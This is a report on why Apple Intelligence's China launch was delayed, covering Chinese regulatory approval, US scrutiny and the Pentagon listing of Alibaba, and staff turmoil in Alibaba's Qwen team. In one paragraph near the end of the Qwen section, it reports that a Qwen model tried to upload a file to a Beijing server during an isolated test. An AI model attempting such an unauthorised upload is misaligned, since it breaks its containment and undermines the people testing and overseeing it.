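| Mac | Not yet | None reported; may not need one |
| Vision Pro | Not yet | None reported; unclear whether it needs one |

The other three devices seem to need a new CAC registration or an extension of the existing one. Approval may not be a formality, since the on-device services the CAC announced in July and September were all for phones.

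The situation at MIIT is harder to judge. Its November notice names tablets and wearables but not computers, so the Mac may need only the CAC's approval. A headset such as the Vision Pro might count as a wearable.

The link to Qwen might need only a local record, so it could in principle reach the Mac before the rest of Apple Intelligence. This could be why Apple briefly posted its Mac guide in August, but Apple has not announced the link for the Mac separately from the other features.

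### Trade tension or a new procedure?

Several things support the *Financial Times*' explanation. Its sources described how bad relations could hold up an application, since the State Council was both reviewing the deal and negotiating over trade. The growth of the CAC's list shows that Chinese companies were getting registrations in the same months. And if Gurman was right in March 2026 that the features had been ready for some time and lacked only approval, technical problems can't account for the last part of the wait.

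But the two sources were anonymous, and they spoke in June 2025, about four months after the reported submission, so they could not have known why the applications would take another thirteen months. There is no public record of a State Council decision on Apple, so it is impossible to check whether the council delayed the applications or when it released them.

The July list suggests that the trade dispute was not the only cause of the delay, because Apple's registration arrived on the same day as those of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, ZTE and South Korea's Samsung. The CAC seems to have been setting up a procedure for AI models on phones and to have dealt with the first applicants together. Ding Shaojiang, an industry analyst, told 陈 and colleagues that the joint registration formally brought AI on phones under regulation, and that treating Chinese and foreign brands alike showed the regulator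 was even-handed. The second batch of registrations in September also fits a procedure that had recently started operating.

This explanation would be stronger if the other six companies had also been waiting since early 2025, but the CAC has not published their application dates. They may have applied much later than Apple. The CAC may also have been ready to register the Chinese services earlier and held them back until it could announce all seven together.

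A new procedure also can't explain why Apple in particular kept Chinese customers waiting, because its rivals hadn't waited for the on-device registration. Cult of Mac reported that Huawei and Xiaomi already offered extensive AI features by June 2025, and MacRumors notes that Apple's Chinese competitors built AI into their phones well before Apple did. OPPO called its own registration a routine compliance step, as one would expect from a company already selling AI products.

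The rivals were not necessarily breaking the rules. They may have used models that the CAC had already registered as ordinary services, or run the AI on servers. Or the CAC may have tolerated features on Chinese phones while it worked out how to register them. Apple could hardly count on the same tolerance, because the CAC had never approved a foreign model and Apple had told customers it would not launch without approval. So even if every company faced the same gap in the procedure, the gap probably hurt Apple more because Apple was foreign.

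If trade tension had been decisive, the approval might also have followed soon after relations improved. China and the United States agreed on a one-year trade truce at the end of October 2025, but the registration came more than eight months later. By then, according to Tolomia, technological competition between the two countries had intensified. Members of Congress were considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese AI, and Alibaba had recently banned its staff from using tools made by the American AI company Anthropic. This was not an obviously good time for a Chinese regulator to favour an American company. Still, trade talks can go well while competition over technology gets worse, and the State Council may have consented months before the CAC finished its own work.

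Trade tension and the new procedure may both have delayed the approvals, at different times. Trade tension is the best available explanation for why the applications stalled in the spring of 2025, because it comes from people who said they knew of the case and nobody has offered another for that period. The new procedure better explains why Apple's registration came in July 2026, together with those of six other companies. The reason for the delay in the year between is the least certain, but if the number on Apple's registration is a date, regulators may have spent some of that year reviewing a new application for Apple's own model.

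## What did Washington object to?

While Apple and Alibaba waited for approval in Beijing, they also faced objections in Washington. In the spring of 2025, American officials questioned Apple about the deal, mainly about what data Alibaba would receive and how the deal might help Chinese AI. Most later US action concerned Alibaba as a company rather than its work for Apple. In the most serious step, the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, a decision Alibaba is fighting in court. The listing does not prohibit Apple's partnership, and no published evidence shows that any US step delayed the launch.

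### Officials question Apple

The objections became public on 17 May 2025, when the *New York Times* reported that the White House and congressional officials had been scrutinising Apple's plan in the preceding months. According to a summary by The American Bazaar, a news site, White House officials and members of the House Select Committee on China had asked Apple executives what data Apple would share with Alibaba and whether Apple was making any commitments to Chinese regulators. The newspaper's anonymous sources said the executives could not answer most of the questions.

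The executives may have been evasive, or Apple may not have had the answers yet, since its application was still pending and the Chinese regulator could ask for changes. Outsiders also had little information because Apple had still not publicly acknowledged the partnership, as 9to5Mac noted.

The officials worried that the deal would help a Chinese company improve its AI, according to Reuters' summary in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Administration is Concerned by Deal to Put Alibaba's AI on iPhones*. MacRumors' *Apple's AI Partnership With Alibaba Draws Scrutiny From Washington* (2025) explains that Chinese AI companies could use data collected through the partnership to improve their models, which might in turn benefit China's military. AppleInsider describes the concern in commercial terms, as a fear that China would compete more strongly with American AI companies.

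The argument about data depends on what user data Alibaba can keep. Officials had good reason to ask about this, because Baidu had reportedly wanted to keep iPhone users' data, and Alibaba did not promise until October 2026 not to train its models on users' requests. The commercial argument is harder to answer. Even if Alibaba never trains on those requests, it gains users, prestige and experience of working with a demanding customer. But it is doubtful that these benefits make much difference, since Qwen became one of the world's most popular families of open models without Apple's help.

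MacRumors also reports that officials at the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were examining Alibaba's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. The Pentagon listed the company about a year later. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the select committee, called the lack of transparency about the agreement "extremely disturbing" and questioned why Apple would choose Alibaba, given the company's alleged connections. Apple had a clear reason to want a Chinese partner, since China accounted for about 20% of its sales, according to AppleInsider.

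Investors reacted to the report, and Alibaba's shares fell the following Monday (Yang, 2025, *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny*). But the summaries of the *Times* report describe only questions and concerns, and mention no order to Apple to change or drop the deal.

### The White House memo

In mid-November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported a more serious allegation, this time about Alibaba alone. In a national security memo, the White House had accused the company of giving technical support to Chinese military "operations" against American targets. According to AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025), the White House also claimed in the memo that Alibaba gives the Chinese authorities and the PLA customer data, including IP addresses, wifi information and payment records.

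The memo contained declassified top-secret intelligence, according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House says Alibaba helping Chinese military target US, FT reports* (2025). But Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) notes that the memo did not detail what the Chinese military was supposedly targeting, and the *Financial Times* could not independently verify the claims.

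Alibaba told AFP that the report was "completely false" and called the leak a malicious effort to undermine President Donald Trump's trade deal with China. That motive is somewhat plausible, because the two countries had agreed on a truce only about two weeks earlier. But a politically motivated leak can still be accurate, so the alleged motive is weak evidence against the report's claims.

The allegation about customer data matters for the Apple deal because a phone can reveal its IP address when it sends a request to an outside chatbot. Apple already had a way to limit this by hiding the IP address, as it does for people who use ChatGPT on its devices without an account.

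John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, responded in a statement on 17 November that Chinese companies are subject to Chinese law anywhere in the world, so Alibaba has "no choice but to give up sensitive data on its customers" (*Moolenaar*, 2025). This argument does not depend on the memo. Moolenaar had already called in May for Alibaba to be removed from US stock exchanges.

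If Moolenaar is right, no promise from Alibaba about user data can be enough. The same reasoning would rule out every other Chinese partner, and Apple had found no way to offer these features in mainland China without one. His argument therefore implies that Apple should either send its partner no user data or keep the features out of China.

### How Alibaba came to be on the 1260H list

Congress first told the Defense Department to list Chinese military companies operating in the United States in 1999. The Pentagon began doing so more than two decades later (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China's biggest companies*). The current list, known as 1260H, is named after a section of a US defence law. Congress wanted it to cover both companies that the Chinese military and security forces control directly and companies that the Pentagon believes contribute to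 China's defence industry (Associated Press, 2026, *Alibaba sues the U.S. for 'Chinese military company' designation*). A private company such as Alibaba can therefore qualify without making weapons or belonging to the army.

The Pentagon first published a list that included Alibaba in February 2026, but withdrew it within minutes without explanation. Bloomberg later reported that White House officials objected because the Pentagon had removed two Chinese memory chipmakers, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), from the list. The officials feared that this would wrongly suggest the chipmakers were no longer a threat, shortly before a planned summit between Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Alibaba's inclusion does not seem to have been the reason for the withdrawal.

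On 8 June, less than a month after the Beijing summit, the Pentagon restored the two chipmakers and published an otherwise similar list. Craig Singleton, who follows the list at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, saw the publication as a sign that the summit had not paused competition between the United States and China.

The new list names 188 entities. CBS News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation* reports 80 companies and their subsidiaries, but the 80 probably includes only parent companies.

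According to Stempel and Chiacu (2026), the Pentagon called Alibaba a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base" because of an affiliation with MIIT, the ministry that licenses phones in China. Military-civil fusion is a Chinese policy that requires private companies to work with the armed forces. The Pentagon also said Alibaba was indirectly affiliated with SASAC, the agency that oversees China's state-owned companies. O'Keeffe notes that the fusion policy could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company that operates in the United States.

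Ordinary dealings with MIIT are not evidence of military work, since Apple also deals with the ministry to get permits for the iPhone. The Pentagon would need to show that Alibaba has a closer relationship with MIIT, but the brief grounds it gave for the listing don't describe one. Those grounds also omit the White House memo's claims about customer data and American targets.

The Pentagon added Baidu to the list on the same day as Alibaba, and had added Tencent in 2025. Apple had considered all three companies as partners, and Baidu reportedly still supplies some technology for the Chinese version. If Apple had chosen Baidu or Tencent instead of Alibaba, it would still have had a partner on the list.

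Alibaba and Baidu said there was no basis for listing them, according to OPB's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* (2026). The Chinese embassy accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". On 22 June, two weeks after the listing, Beijing announced sanctions on ten American companies with links to the military.

### What the listing forbids

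Being on the list is mainly a limit on what the Pentagon can buy, at least in its direct effect, and is not a formal sanction. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies or the subsidiaries they control. From 2027 it also can't buy their products or services through third parties. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) cites a source who said listed Chinese technology companies feared the second ban would remove their products from American defence contractors' supply chains.

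A separate restriction on lobbying, which also took effect on 30 June, hurt Alibaba sooner. It bars the Pentagon from working with any company whose lobbyists also represent a company on the list. *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to DoD blacklist* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that lobbying firms had to choose between Chinese clients and American defence contractors, and dropped the Chinese clients. Alibaba told the court that all of its more than two dozen registered lobbyists had withdrawn their registrations, while Baptista and Chen's source says Alibaba fired dozens of them. Either way, Alibaba lost its lobbyists in Washington just as it began trying to get off the list.

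Stan (2026) explains in *Alibaba sues the Pentagon to get off its Chinese military companies list* that the listing does not by itself stop American companies from doing business with Alibaba. Apple's partnership therefore remains lawful. The 2027 ban on indirect purchases also seems unlikely to affect the partnership much, because the ban applies to what the Pentagon buys and the Qwen extension is for mainland iPhones.

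The larger risk for Apple is that the listing could lead to harsher trade restrictions, which O'Keeffe says can follow this kind of warning to American investors. If Washington later prohibited American companies from using Alibaba's technology, Apple would have to change the Chinese version or withdraw it. Investors did not seem to expect such a ban soon. Alibaba's US-traded shares were down only 1% on the afternoon the company was added to the list, although the list's brief publication in February had given the market four months' warning.

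### Alibaba's lawsuit

Alibaba and its US subsidiary sued the Defense Department on 23 June in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They say the Pentagon's findings have "no basis in fact or law". In the complaint, Alibaba argues that none of its directors has a military affiliation and that it makes products for shopping, logistics and business computing, not for defence or intelligence.

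The company also objects to the way the Pentagon reached its decision. According to Quartz (2026), Alibaba spent months trying to resolve the matter directly. It offered evidence that it had no involvement with the PLA, answered questions and submitted a formal written reply, but says it never heard back. It learned of its listing from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* sets out Alibaba's legal claims. Alibaba argues that the Pentagon violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn government decisions that are arbitrary or lack evidence. It also argues that the designation violated the Fifth Amendment because it was unconstitutionally vague and made without due process. Finally, it argues that the lobbying restriction violates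 the First Amendment by taking away its voice in dealings with the federal government.

Alibaba says it is the main gateway to the Chinese market for many American businesses, and complains that the Pentagon's label "casts a shadow over every U.S. relationship the company maintains". Its relationship with Apple, one of the best known of these, has continued.

The government has so far mostly had to defend the lobbying restriction, because Alibaba asked for urgent relief from it on 30 June. In a joint filing three days later, Pentagon officials said the restriction "fully complies with the US Constitution" but agreed to a temporary pause so the court could consider the matter. Judge Eumi Lee approved the pause on 5 July. The government filed its opposition to Alibaba's request on 21 July, and on 30 July it produced the administrative record, the documents an agency bases its decision on.

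On 26 October the court granted Alibaba a preliminary injunction. The injunction bars the government from refusing Pentagon contracts to companies because they, their parent companies or their subsidiaries use firms that lobby for Alibaba. Alibaba can therefore share lobbyists with defence contractors again while the case continues. Dow Jones' *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026) calls the ruling a legal win, but Alibaba remains on the list, and the court has yet to decide whether the Pentagon had good grounds for putting it there.

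Rulings in other cases suggest that Alibaba has a reasonable chance. The Pentagon justified listing the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec in a single sentence, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The Pentagon said that SASAC indirectly owned the company and that WuXi was indirectly affiliated with the PLA and another state agency. In August a federal court in Washington temporarily blocked the listing. The same month, an appeals court found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that the unclassified evidence did not support the Pentagon's conclusion about the company, and told a lower court to reconsider the case.

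The WuXi ruling does not bind the court in California. The Pentagon's claim about SASAC looks weaker against Alibaba than against WuXi, because the Pentagon alleges only an indirect affiliation, not ownership. But the Pentagon also alleges that Alibaba is affiliated with MIIT, and Alibaba would have to defeat that claim as well.

### Congress turns to other targets

Members of Congress continued to criticise Alibaba in 2026, but their known objections to the Apple deal date from 2025. Moolenaar welcomed the June list as "a warning to American businesses, all levels of government, and the American people", according to Space War's *Pentagon says Alibaba, Baidu and other tech firms aiding China's military*. He urged American companies, which would include Apple, to stop doing business with the companies on the list. That month he and Elise Stefanik, a member of the House intelligence committee,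 wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to demand strict enforcement of the lobbying restriction.

Citing national security, a bipartisan group of senators wrote to Apple that summer urging it to drop plans to buy memory chips from CXMT and YMTC, as Stan (2026) reported on 30 July in *Senators warn Apple off Chinese memory chips*. This was two weeks after the Chinese regulator announced that it had registered Apple Intelligence, which had put the Alibaba partnership back in the news. The senators may have considered the chips more urgent than the partnership because Apple could still cancel a planned purchase. Chips can also end up in phones sold anywhere, while Apple uses Qwen only in China.

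### Did Washington delay the launch?

None of the known US steps required Apple to stop, and its preparations continued after each of them.

| US step | Known legal effect on the Apple deal | What followed in China |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to Apple, reported on 17 May 2025 | None | Apple may have filed a new application in June 2025 |
| White House memo, reported in mid-November 2025 | None | Apple briefly posted a feedback form for Chinese users in late November |
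| 1260H listing, 8 June 2026 | None | The CAC registered Apple's service on 8 July |

The listing is the easiest step to judge, and it does not seem to have delayed the launch. Beijing could have responded to it by making Apple wait longer, but the Chinese regulator registered Apple's service on 8 July, exactly a month after the listing. On 4 November, Apple began testing the Chinese version with Alibaba's technology, according to Euronews' *Apple begins AI trial in China, powered by Alibaba* (2026). This was nine days after the court ruling that left Alibaba on the list.

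The questioning in 2025 is harder to rule out as a cause of the wait, because it took place in private and Apple could have slowed down or changed its plans without saying so. Apple reportedly trained its own model for China, which would reduce its dependence on Alibaba and might have reassured officials worried about data. If Apple did this because of the questions, Washington may have indirectly lengthened the wait, since a new model would have needed a new application. But no source gives this as the reason, and Apple builds its AI features mainly on its own models in other countries too.

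American pressure may also have made Beijing less willing to approve the deal, since Washington's suspicion of Alibaba was part of the poor relations between the two countries. But the *Financial Times*' sources linked the stalled applications to the trade dispute, and there is no sign that the Chinese authorities were reacting to Washington's questions to Apple.

The political consequences are much better documented. Apple's executives faced questions from the White House and Congress that they reportedly could not answer, and the Pentagon now officially links Alibaba, Apple's main Chinese AI partner, to China's military. Apple will also have to defend its choice of partner for as long as the Chinese version uses Qwen, whereas a delay would have ended with the launch.

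## What went wrong inside Alibaba's Qwen team?

Lin Junyang, the Qwen team's technical lead, left in March 2026 during a reorganisation he reportedly disagreed with. Another senior researcher left the same day, a third had left in January, and staff complained to Alibaba's leaders about a shortage of computing power. Alibaba kept releasing new models, and no published report appears to link the upheaval to the delay of Apple Intelligence.

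In a TechNode article published on 6 November 2026, two days after Apple's beta came out, Lucia describes the Apple deal as the high point of a rapid but difficult rise. Lucia writes that internal scepticism, strong competition and senior departures shaped Qwen long before it was known around the world. That timing fits the scepticism better than the best-known departures, because Qwen was already the most downloaded family of open models when Lin resigned.

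### Doubts inside Alibaba

Some of Qwen's first sceptics worked for Alibaba. Some teams kept using Meta's Llama well into 2024, and two Alibaba businesses, the travel service Fliggy and the wholesale marketplace Alibaba.com, later experimented with DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so these experiments took place around the time Apple chose Alibaba, or afterwards. Lucia does not say how long they lasted or what the two businesses thought of R1. Any business that needs AI has good reason to try a competitor's free model, so the experiments are weak evidence that Qwen was poor.

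Publishing Qwen's weights helped to change minds. Outside developers adapted the models and passed improvements back to the team, which credited this feedback for Qwen2.5's gains in languages, coding and mathematics. More teams inside Alibaba then began to use it. According to Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, an English adaptation of a report by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, Alibaba also had a commercial reason to give the models away, since companies that start with a free Qwen model sometimes go on to buy services from Alibaba Cloud.

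### The sprint to Qwen3

R1 put Chinese AI companies under pressure to offer stronger reasoning at a lower price. Lucia, citing The Information, writes that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, repeatedly asked executives how development was going. In the final sprint before Qwen3, employees kept mattresses under their desks for naps, and some slept only a few hours in the last week.

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 as eight models with published weights. Its main new feature was a choice between two modes. In "thinking" mode, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This helps with hard math problems, but it is slow and expensive because the model generates every step one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the faster mode, the model answers directly. A company can therefore use the same model for a difficult calculation and for shortening an email, without paying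 for long reasoning each time.

The largest Qwen3 model also saves computing power through a design called a mixture of experts. Much of the network is divided into separate parts, the experts, and a small component chooses a few of them for each token. The model uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters, or weights, at a time, so each token needs roughly a tenth of the calculation it would need if the model used them all. The design saves much less memory, because the next token may need different experts and the operator has to keep all of them available. It therefore suits a cloud company's servers much better than a phone.

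### The resignations

Lin resigned while Qwen seemed to outsiders to be doing well. Alibaba had presented Qwen3.5 on the eve of the Lunar New Year in February 2026. On 2 March it released four small versions for devices such as smartphones, and Elon Musk praised them. Lin handed in his resignation the next afternoon, and shortly after midnight on 4 March he posted on X, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen."

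Lin had joined Alibaba in 2019 and led the Qwen project since 2022. In 2025, at 32, he became the youngest person to reach P10, one of the company's highest technical ranks, according to Caixin (2026). Yu Bowen left on the same day as Lin. He had run post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason after it has learned from huge amounts of text. Hui Binyuan, who led Qwen's coding models, had moved to Meta in January. Several younger researchers also reportedly resigned on 4 March. One colleague wrote that "Qwen is nothing without its people", adapting a line OpenAI's staff had used about their own company during its leadership crisis.

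Alibaba had lost AI researchers before. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) counts the March resignations as the third wave of departures. The first came in 2022, when Alibaba's research institute, DAMO, laid off about 30% of its staff. The second included Zhou Chang, an earlier technical lead of Qwen, who went to ByteDance.

### What Alibaba planned to change

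Lin's team was part of Tongyi Lab, Alibaba's AI research arm, which is run by Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. The team worked almost like an independent company, with its own staff for pre-training (the first, largest stage of training), post-training and the computing systems that training runs on. It built language, image and coding models.

Tongyi Lab planned to split the Qwen team into separate units for pre-training, post-training, visual understanding and image generation. These units would merge with related teams elsewhere in the lab, including the one behind Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's image and video model.

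The plan went against Lin's view of how to build models. He had argued for about a year that the people responsible for different stages of training should work more closely together. He had also tried to unite the teams for language, images, video and code, because he thought this would make training more efficient. At one point, the Qwen team proposed merging with the Wanxiang team. When that failed, it developed its own image model.

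ByteDance organises work on its main models by training stage, much as Tongyi Lab intended to, while Tencent has moved towards closer integration. So the plan was not obviously a mistake, but it would have reduced Lin's responsibilities.

### Three explanations

Lin has not publicly explained his decision in detail, and neither he nor Alibaba answered City News Service's questions for its article *Tech Chief of Alibaba's Qwen Team Abruptly Steps Down*. The explanations come mostly from unnamed people who spoke to three Chinese news outlets.

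LatePost's account, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* (2026), gives most weight to the reorganisation but also describes a longer conflict over what Qwen was for. As the team moved into robotics, speech and image generation, it began to duplicate the work of other teams in the lab. Some people at Alibaba asked whether free models made it harder to sell access to paid ones. Some executives called Qwen3.5 a "half-finished product". Alibaba had also spent heavily to promote the Qwen app over the Lunar New Year, without getting much closer to ByteDance's rival assistant, Doubao.

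36Kr reports the same reorganisation but focuses more on resources. The core Qwen team had just over 100 people, according to Cheng, while ByteDance's equivalent reportedly had close to 2,000. Since 2023 the Qwen team had released more than 400 open models and tried to keep its flagship competitive. Several members said a lack of computing capacity had long slowed their work.

Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, blames competition within the company. The source cited in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) said Alibaba had made Lin compete with Steven Hoi, an AI scholar who joined in February 2025. Large Chinese internet companies sometimes give several teams the same important project to see which does best, a practice called horse racing. The source expected Zhou Hao, a researcher Alibaba had recently hired from Google DeepMind, to compete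 next. He also reported directly to Zhou Jingren.

The reorganisation is the best supported of these causes. LatePost and 36Kr both describe it, and Alibaba's executives discussed it with staff. An AI-generated summary of Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) also mentions disputes over whether to separate pre-training from post-training and over the team's wish to control its own computing systems.

Yicai's explanation relies on one insider, who said Hoi's results were disappointing while Lin's team delivered Qwen3.5. If so, Lin was doing better than Hoi and had less reason to leave. Zhou Hao's arrival is a more convincing reason, and Recode China AI reports that Lin found this change hard to accept.

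The shortage of computing power is well documented, but it had lasted a long time, so it doesn't explain why Lin left that week. It could still have influenced him, since Recode China AI points out that leading a smaller part of Qwen would have given him access to fewer chips.

### Management's reply

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, and other leaders met Tongyi Lab staff about twelve hours after Lin's post. They said they were expanding Qwen and that the changes had nothing to do with internal politics. Jiang Fang, the head of personnel, said the company wanted to add talent and resources, but admitted that it had explained its plans badly.

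Liu Dayiheng, a member of the Qwen team, asked the executives many of the staff's questions. Employees wanted to know why outside customers, including start-ups building their own models, could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud when Qwen's researchers could not get enough. Zhou Jingren acknowledged the shortage and attributed the difference to "historical reasons". He mentioned a broader plan but gave no details.

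The difference has an obvious commercial explanation, though Zhou does not seem to have given it. A customer's purchase brings in revenue at once, while research may take months to pay off, if it does at all. Alibaba was also promoting the Qwen app, which needs computing power to answer its users.

Tongyi Lab could grow while Lin's part of it shrank, so management's description of the changes as an expansion is consistent with LatePost's report that Lin would lose responsibilities. But the promise of more resources did not address his reported objection to separating the stages of training. Jiang also ruled out making whatever exception it took to get him back, according to Recode China AI.

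### Who took over

Zhou Hao took over post-training from Yu, although 36Kr reported on the day of the meeting that Zhou's formal role was still under discussion. He had worked on multi-step reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini 3.0. In this method, a model learns from the results of a series of actions.

Zhou Jingren kept control of Tongyi Lab and took a leading role in developing Qwen, according to Li (2026). This put the executive responsible for the disputed reorganisation more directly in charge of the models. On 5 March, Alibaba also announced a task force under Wu, Zhou Jingren and the group's chief technology officer, Wu Zeming, to draw on resources from the whole company, Pan and Chen reported for Reuters. The task force at least responded to the complaints about resources, though Alibaba did not say how much more computing power the researchers would get.

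### Qwen's models since March

An investor told 36Kr that if the group left, Qwen could fall behind by six months to a year while Alibaba rebuilt the team. The later releases show no obvious gap of that length. Qwen3.8-Max was out by early August, five months after Lin resigned, and Qwen4-Max followed on 16 November. It is impossible to know whether the models would have been better or arrived earlier if the team had stayed together.

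How well Qwen has kept up depends on the month and the test. The website Arena asks people to choose between answers from two unnamed models and ranks models by these votes. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmark results into one score.

| Model | Ranking | Date (2026) | Qwen's result | Leading Chinese rival's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | Arena, overall | 3–9 August | 6th | Kimi K3, 14th |
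| Qwen3.8-Max | Arena, overall | 16–22 November | 26th | Kimi K3, 22nd |
| Qwen4-Max | Artificial Analysis index | November | 43 points | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 points |

In August, Qwen3.8-Max was the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena, ten points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). By late November it had fallen twenty places. Its score had dropped only 13 points, from 1497 to 1484, but competitors had released many stronger models. IT之家 notes that Arena measures user preference rather than capability, and that small differences may not mean much. Qwen4-Max entered Arena's separate ranking of AI agents in 18th place the same week.

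TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) is the source for the index score of 43. In late October, before Qwen4-Max appeared, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Qwen is therefore well behind the best American models and slightly behind the Kimi models from Moonshot, one of the start-ups Apple approached in 2024.

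Alibaba's own tests of Qwen4-Max are more flattering in places. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports a score of 75.7 on one coding test, just ahead of Opus 5.5 at 74.2. But on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model carries out tasks through the command line, it scored 48.5, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. The clearest improvement is in cost. On Alibaba's internal test of office tasks, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67.

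Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, although Wu had promised staff the day after Lin's exit that the company would keep to its open-source strategy. Stan describes this as a change from earlier Qwen flagships, but Cheng was already writing about Alibaba's closed flagship models in March, so the change may be less sharp than Stan suggests. Alibaba plans to release small and medium-sized Qwen4 models openly, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. Keeping the largest model closed while releasing smaller ones fits Recode China AI's March prediction that Alibaba would invest less in open models but not abandon them immediately. However, Alibaba's spending on open and closed models isn't public.

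A new security concern also arose in October, when the AI company Cohere said that an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Alibaba said it had removed training data that could make Qwen4-Max better at cyberattacks and added training against chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but neither measure directly addresses the problem Cohere described.

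### Two billion downloads

Qwen's popularity with developers kept growing through the upheaval. In August, the model-sharing site Hugging Face published a count of 2026 downloads that showed about 2.045 billion for Qwen, 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

Alibaba reported more than 3 billion downloads. Fortune (2026) reports that these came in the previous six months, while CCPIT calls them a cumulative total across all platforms, including the Chinese site ModelScope. CCPIT is probably right. Recode China AI puts Qwen's total on Hugging Face at 700 million by January 2026. Adding the 2.045 billion from 2026 gives about 2.75 billion, and downloads from other sites could easily account for the rest.

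These numbers are a poor measure of how the team coped with the resignations, because people keep downloading old models for years. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the site's report, none of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face dated from 2026, and models with fewer than 1 billion parameters accounted for 83% of all downloads to date. Much of Qwen's total therefore probably comes from small models that the team released before Lin left.

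Downloads also don't measure how much people use a model or pay for it. Lu notes that in one week of February 2026 Qwen was missing from the top five on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. In the first half of 2025 Alibaba Cloud had 27% of China's AI cloud market, while ByteDance's Volcano Engine had 49.2%. According to LatePost, this commercial weakness made some people at Alibaba question the value of Qwen's open models.

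### Did the upheaval affect Apple?

The accounts by LatePost, 36Kr and Yicai do not mention Apple, and Lucia does not connect the resignations to the launch delay either.

The resignations also probably caused little of the delay. Lin left about ten months after the first expected launch date, May 2025, so his departure cannot have caused Apple to miss that date or the others forecast for 2025. By the time he left, the features reportedly needed only approval.

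The Qwen team's earlier shortages of computing power and staff could have affected Apple more, because they came while Apple was preparing the Chinese version. Alibaba reportedly helped train Apple's own model for China (MacRumors, 2026). If Qwen's researchers did that work, they had to fit it in alongside their own releases. But no source says who at Alibaba worked with Apple, or that Apple had to wait for them.

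Apple had reportedly thought DeepSeek's team too small to support it. Qwen's core team was also small, but Alibaba's large cloud business could presumably supply engineers even after the researchers left. This may be why the loss of Qwen's technical lead did not visibly disrupt the partnership.

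## What does Alibaba supply in the version now being tested?

Alibaba mainly supplies Qwen, an optional cloud service that answers some requests from Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. Alibaba reportedly also helped Apple train the model that runs on the phone, and it probably provides the software that filters this model's output. Most everyday features, such as notification summaries and live translation, rely on Apple's own model and work without a Qwen account. Baidu provides image search.

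Apple has not published a full account of which model does what. Much of the detail comes from Chinese journalists who tried the beta or had their own sources.

### A notification summary

Apple's own AI model summarises notifications on mainland iPhones (those sold in mainland China, with model numbers ending in CH/A). If a group chat produces thirty messages while the phone is locked, the model condenses the stacked notifications into a line or two on the lock screen. *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿), describes the model as a version of the Apple Foundation Models, Apple's family of models, customised for mainland China.

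The owner has to turn on Apple Intelligence once, but does not have to approve each summary or sign in to Qwen. 爱范儿's *实测 iPhone 国行 AI* (2026) found that notification summaries and photo searches in everyday language only worked properly after the phone had indexed its contents, which could take a day or two.

The messages should stay on the phone. According to 爱范儿, Apple says it does not store the personal data that on-device features use and cannot access it. But text in a test version of iOS 27 describes anonymous information that Apple would collect and share in aggregate, so some information may still leave the phone.

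### A draft written by Qwen

In Writing Tools, Apple's model handles basic edits to existing text. Users choose "Compose with Qwen" to generate new text from a description. 王智远, in *苹果选择千问，阿里AI拿到大结果* (2026), points out that the name copies "Compose with ChatGPT", the equivalent option abroad.

DoNews' *一文看清楚：iPhone 国行 AI主要有哪些功能* (2026) gives the example of an employee who wants to tell the boss that this month's targets are impossible without more staff or less work. The employee can type the blunt version and ask Qwen to turn it into a tactful report that keeps the main request.

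The employee must first enable the Qwen extension and sign in with a Qwen or Apple account. The phone then sends the instruction and the blunt text to Alibaba's servers, where a Qwen model writes the draft and sends it back. According to 爱范儿, Apple's users get several Qwen models, which Alibaba will keep updating, so the same request may go to a different model next year.

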